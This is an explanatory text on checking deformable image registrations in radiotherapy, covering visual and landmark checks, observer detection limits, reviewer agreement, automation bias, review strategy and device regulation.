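*Review and recommendations on deformable image registration uncertainties for radiotherapy applications* calls the 2–3 mm limit unachievable in practice. In the tests of conventional software described earlier, average errors were 2.44 mm for the best approaches in the head and neck and 3.29 mm for commercial programs. Many individual points must therefore be more than 3 mm out, so a department that enforced the limit everywhere would reject a lot of usable registrations.

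For individual patients, Lowther and colleagues recommend a more practical test. Radiotherapy treats a margin of tissue around the tumour to allow for errors, and the visible mismatch between the scans should be no larger than the registration error the team assumed when calculating that margin. If the team assumed 2 mm and the overlay shows 4 mm, the margin is too small. Copied outlines should lie within one or two voxels of the organ's visible edge.

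### How to check a registration

In the earlier example of the patient with a pelvic tumour, the software has warped the planning CT to match a later CT. The team wants to copy the outlines and work out how much radiation each organ has received.

The reviewer should first confirm that the software received the right scans. *Improving patient specific quality assurance for image registration* (Yuen, Poder and colleagues, 2025) describes how an Australian hospital applied the task group's process to more than 100 registrations in a year. Oncologists there used the registrations to outline tumours on a planning CT with the help of PET. Vague requests could lead staff to register the wrong type of image, a scan from before chemotherapy instead of after it, or even another patient's scan. PET also takes much longer than CT and blurs the tumour over many breaths, so the PET and CT images from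 a combined scanner might not match even before staff registered them to the planning scan.

For a learned method, the reviewer should also check whether the organ, contrast, voxel size and preprocessing match those the developer has tested. If the developer tested only T1-weighted brain scans, a FLAIR scan should be registered with a different method, even if the network's output looks good.

The reviewer then compares the warped and fixed images. An overlay shows one image in colour on top of the other. A checkerboard view alternates squares from the two images, so a misaligned border has steps where the squares meet. The reviewer should look at slices in all three planes, because a 5 mm shift towards the feet can be hard to see in horizontal slices, which look much like their neighbours. Some displays also show errors more clearly than others. In an example from *Evaluating registration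 error*, a forum discussion about the imaging program 3D Slicer, a small misalignment looks like slight blurring in a blended image but is obvious when an outline from one scan lies over the other.

Next, the reviewer marks a few matching landmarks near the tumour and the organs at risk, and measures how far apart they are. According to the European guidance, marking 100 pairs by hand takes 40 to 60 minutes, so five pairs would take roughly three minutes. In the pelvis, the landmarks might be calcifications, implanted markers or the corners of bones, though bone landmarks are little help in checking the bowel. A good result applies only near the landmarks. *Treatment-position magnetic resonance imaging reduces bony-landmark co-registration error in head and neck* reports this limitation for its own deformable registrations, because all six landmarks lay inside the region the software had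 optimised.

The reviewer should check the displacement field separately. Software can draw it as a bent grid or as a map of the Jacobian determinant. Bones should keep their shape, and the reviewer should look closely wherever the determinant is below 0 or above 2. If the team will sum doses, it also helps to map the smallest registration error that would cause an unacceptable dose error. For example, if the team can tolerate a dose error of 10 percentage points, a 2 mm registration error reaches that limit where the dose falls by 5 points per millimetre, and a 10 mm error reaches it where the dose falls by 1 point per millimetre.

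Finally, the reviewer decides what the registration is good enough for. Yuen and colleagues' department used the task group's accuracy levels. Level 0 means the whole scan is aligned, and level 1 means the region of interest is. At level 3, staff may use the registration only for diagnosis, and at level 4 they discard it and view the scans side by side. If the result is poor, staff may be able to correct it by adding outlines or matching points to guide the software, or they can redo it by another method. The department sometimes went back to a rigid registration, for example when the patient's arms were up in one scan and down in the other.

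If a network produced the bad result, an iterative method is a sensible second attempt because it doesn't depend on the network's training data. Agreement between the two methods would be reassuring, but it wouldn't prove the registration is correct, since both might match the same misleading border.

### The smallest error that people notice

*Visual assessment of the accuracy of retrospective registration of MR and CT* (Fitzpatrick, Hill and colleagues, 1998) tested two experienced observers on brain scans. Markers screwed into the patients' skulls were visible on both CT and MRI, so the researchers knew the correct alignment to within about 0.5 mm. They misaligned each of five scan pairs in 14 ways, with errors spread roughly evenly between 0 and 10 mm. The observers estimated the error at five places around the head, using three viewing methods. The researchers then checked whether each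 estimate fell on the same side of a threshold as the true error, for thresholds from 1 to 6 mm.

No viewing method worked well at the 1 mm error threshold. At thresholds of 2 mm and above, observers using two of the methods were right at least 80% of the time. At 2 mm, however, an observer who always answered "more than 2 mm" would have scored about as well, because roughly 80% of the errors were larger than that. But one method also had a kappa above 0.6 at every threshold from 2 mm upwards. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for chance alone to 1 for perfect agreement, so the observers were seeing real differences.

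Fitzpatrick and colleagues warn that their results depend strongly on the mix of errors shown to observers. Clinics see a very different mix, with far more good registrations than bad ones. If 50 of 1,000 registrations fail, as in the previous section's example, and a reviewer correctly judges 80% of the good registrations and 80% of the bad ones, only about one in six of the reviewer's objections will be justified, and other clinicians might soon stop taking them seriously.

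The smallest error that observers can detect also depends on the images and the direction of the error. When observers compared PET with MRI scans of the brain, all of them noticed sideways and front-to-back shifts of 2 mm, but some missed head-to-foot shifts smaller than 3 mm. At least one observer did not notice some rotations until they reached 4 degrees, which would move a point 80 mm from the axis by 5.6 mm.

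People can see far smaller errors in much easier conditions. *Accuracy of 3D volumetric image registration based on CT, MR and PET/CT* used two identical CT images, displayed so that any misalignment made the colour of the skin uneven. All eight observers detected a shift of 0.16 mm. Real image pairs are never identical, so this result is a best case, but it suggests that better displays could help reviewers.

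All these observers judged rigid shifts and rotations, which affect the whole head. A deformable registration can be nearly perfect everywhere except beside the tumour, and a reviewer who doesn't look at that spot will miss the error. The detection limits from the rigid tests are therefore probably optimistic for deformable registration.

People also miss very large errors. In *Investigation of the clinical inter-observer bias in prostate fiducial marker image registration*, several observers aligned CT and MRI scans using gold markers in the prostate. Their results usually differed from the clinical registration by less than 1 mm, but one observer's registration was wrong by 73 mm, which the researchers noticed only when they analysed the data. Having a person do the registration therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, but a quick look by somebody else would probably have caught this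 error.

### Why errors inside uniform tissue are invisible

Inside a uniform patch of liver, a wrong arrow may barely change the warped image. Suppose the team wants to know how much radiation a point in a perfectly uniform patch received. The correct arrow from that point is 2 mm long, but the software produces a 12 mm arrow that also ends inside the patch. The overlay, checkerboard and difference image are identical with either arrow.

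The dose is not identical. If it changes by 5 percentage points per millimetre along the direction of the error, reading it 10 mm away gives an error of 50 points. A reviewer could not find this error by studying the warped image, because the image contains no trace of it. For this reason, *Dose accumulation for MR-guided adaptive radiotherapy* calls a visual check necessary but not sufficient. The manual for MITK, a medical imaging toolkit, calls visual inspection a "weak surrogate" for testing accuracy against good reference data.

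The displacement field may reveal the error. If the arrows lengthen from 2 mm to 12 mm over a distance of 20 mm, the tissue there appears to have stretched by half, and the Jacobian determinant is about 1.5. The European guidance cites MRI measurements of real livers in which the determinant stayed between 0.85 and 1.10. If the same change is spread over 100 mm, the determinant is only 1.10, at the top of that range, so a smooth enough error can pass this test too.

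How much a registration error matters depends on how the registration will be used. Lowther and colleagues point out that errors inside an organ are harmless if the team only wants to copy its outline, provided the edge is right. When summing doses, an error at any voxel matters. A reviewer can therefore be right to approve a registration for copying the liver's outline but reject it for adding up the dose inside the liver.

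### Whether reviewers agree with each other

A check is unreliable if the result depends on who does it. In *A Standardized Protocol for Efficient and Reliable Quality Control of Brain Registration*, Benhajali, Badhwar and colleagues (2020) asked nine experts to grade 100 brain registrations as "OK", "Maybe" or "Fail". They saw nine slices of each brain and could flip between the patient's scan and a template. Red bands marked the acceptable positions of landmarks such as the ventricles and the outline of the brain. The experts clicked on anything outside the bands, and two overlapping clicks meant "Fail".

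Even with these fairly mechanical rules, the average kappa between experts was 0.54. The test set contained nearly equal numbers of the three grades, so two people grading at random would agree on about a third of the images. A kappa of 0.54 therefore corresponds to agreement on roughly 69% of them. The experts agreed most on clear failures. Benhajali and colleagues conclude that one person can reliably separate failures from the rest, but that the three-way grading needs a panel of at least three experts.

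They also recruited volunteers with no background in brain imaging through Zooniverse, a website where the public helps with research. The volunteers' combined verdict agreed well with the experts' (kappa 0.76). Much of the skill therefore seems to come from clear instructions and a picture of what counts as wrong, which is encouraging for hospitals that want to train more staff to check registrations.

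The protocol was made for research on brain function, where small errors matter less than in radiotherapy. The band around the brain's outline was about 8 mm thick, so a 3 mm error could easily pass. A radiotherapy department would need much narrower bands, and its reviewers would probably agree less often because more registrations would be close to the limit.

### Time, fatigue and automation bias

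A visual check takes minutes, according to the European guidance, while the registration itself may take only seconds. Caversaccio and co-authors describe visual inspection of CT and MRI matches as tiring and time-consuming, and proposed software that colours the badly aligned regions so that the user knows where to look. Benhajali and colleagues make the same complaint about brain studies, in which standard software may give the reviewer dozens of slices per person. Neither group measured how much accuracy drops as reviewers tire, but reviewers probably pay less attention after checking many registrations in a day.

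The objection about time is most serious in online adaptive radiotherapy, because the patient has to lie on the treatment couch until the new plan is ready. Even ten extra minutes of checking could do harm, because the bladder keeps filling and the scan becomes out of date. However, software can map image similarity or the Jacobian determinant in seconds and calculate a round-trip error in tens of seconds, so staff could inspect only the few places that look suspicious. Lowther and colleagues think that an overlay alone is probably enough when staff align the scan of the day with the planning CT. Summing the dose needs more checks, but the team can often do them after the patient has gone home.

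Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Clinicians checking registrations seem especially prone to it, because the software presents a finished image that usually looks convincing and is right most of the time. None of the observer studies above measured this bias. Fitzpatrick and colleagues asked their observers to estimate the error in millimetres, and most of the image pairs had a noticeable error. Those conditions are very different from those of a clinician who has just approved 50 good registrations and has an "Approve" button on the screen.

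Yuen and colleagues describe how misplaced trust in a registration could affect treatment. The person who registers the scans may rate the result level 3, good enough only for diagnosis, but the oncologist may overlook the report and assume level 1. If the oncologist then draws the tumour where the misaligned PET image shows it, the radiation will miss part of the target.

In response, the department added a second check by a physicist, after the oncologist has drawn the target but before anyone plans the treatment. The physicist compares the oncologist's outline with the bright region on the PET image. The two should match if the registration is accurate, but when it is inaccurate, a close match is a warning sign because it suggests that the oncologist followed the misplaced image. The check is clever because it lets the physicist assess both the registration and how the clinician used it.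 However, Yuen and colleagues don't report how many errors it caught or how long it took, so its value is uncertain.

Signing off on a registration makes a clinician responsible for its errors, but doesn't make those errors more likely to be found if the clinician has neither the time nor the tools to inspect the deformation field. A department could test its sign-off process by occasionally inserting a registration with a known error, well before treatment, and counting how many reviewers object. Having reviewers record the landmark distances they measured would also help, because it is harder to write down a number without looking than to tick a box.

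### Reviewing every case, the risky cases or the software itself

In the previous section's example, an automatic checker passed 860 of 1,000 registrations on familiar scans, and five of those were failures. If a person spends five minutes on each of the 860 and catches four of the five failures, the review takes about 72 hours, or 18 hours per failure found. After the change of scanner, the weakened checker passed 750 registrations, of which 120 were failures. If the reviewer again catches 80%, each failure found takes 39 minutes. These figures are invented, and a person may well miss the same failures as the software, but the example shows why the value of review depends so much on how often registrations fail.

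Eighteen hours of review may be reasonable if the error would have overdosed someone's bowel. It would be hard to justify in a large research study where one bad registration barely changes the average. A rule that treats all registrations alike will therefore spend too much time on some and too little on others. Lowther and colleagues partly agree. They want staff to verify each registration before use, but with an effort that suits its purpose.

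Rejecting every imperfect registration may also leave clinicians worse off, because they then have to compare the scans unaided. In *Evaluation of Local Tumor Outcomes Following Microwave Ablation of Colorectal Liver Metastases*, readers assessed whether the treatment, which destroys tumours with heat, had destroyed tissue far enough beyond the tumour. Their agreement, on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, was 0.18 by eye, 0.43 with rigid registration and 0.67 with deformable registration. Agreement isn't accuracy, however, and a faulty registration could lead all the readers to the same wrong answer.

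Testing the software locally before clinical use, which medical physicists call commissioning, can prevent many failures from reaching a reviewer. Task Group 132 recommends tests on physical phantoms, digital phantoms (artificial images with a known deformation) and clinical scans. *Practical quantification of image registration accuracy following the AAPM TG‐132 report framework* explains how to run its numerical tests with free software and spreadsheets. Lowther and colleagues want departments to repeat the tests every year and after each software upgrade. For a network, it would also make sense to repeat them after a change of scanner or scanning protocol, since the network can fail on new images even if the software hasn't changed.

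Digital phantoms are less informative about networks than about conventional programs, because a phantom may look quite unlike the hospital's own scans, and a network could do well on one and badly on the other. The most useful local test therefore uses scans of the hospital's own patients. Marking 20 pairs of landmarks in each of 30 patients would take about five hours at half a minute per pair, which is little time to spend checking software that may register thousands of scans.

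Local testing can't replace checking each patient's registration. If registration fails in none of 30 test patients, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 patients without a failure. The test is also likely to lack patients with rare anatomy, whose images a network is most likely to register incorrectly.

It seems most sensible to test the network locally first, then briefly check every registration that will affect treatment. Staff can reserve landmark and displacement-field checks for cases where the scan is unusual, the anatomy has changed a lot or the dose gradient is steep. No trial has compared this arrangement with full review of every case, so it rests on the observer studies and on arithmetic like that above. Consistent procedures also seem to help. The European guidance cites a workshop on repeat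 radiotherapy where a standard process based on registration made 24 participants' summed doses more consistent.

### What the law requires

Device law deals mostly with the product and its manufacturer. In the United States, a manufacturer must state the intended use of its registration software, and the Food and Drug Administration clears the software for that use. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to. Since 2 February 2026, manufacturers have also had to follow the Quality Management System Regulation, which incorporates an international standard requiring them to monitor user feedback. These rules do not specify how a hospital should inspect an individual registration.

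The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, requires manufacturers to define a device's intended purpose and to keep collecting evidence about its safety and performance after sale. The EU's AI Act goes further on human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

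Current products may make that kind of oversight difficult. According to the European guidance, many commercial programs still lack the tools it recommends as a minimum. Lowther and colleagues ask vendors to let users export the displacement field so that others can check it. A clinician who can see only the warped image cannot find an error inside the liver.
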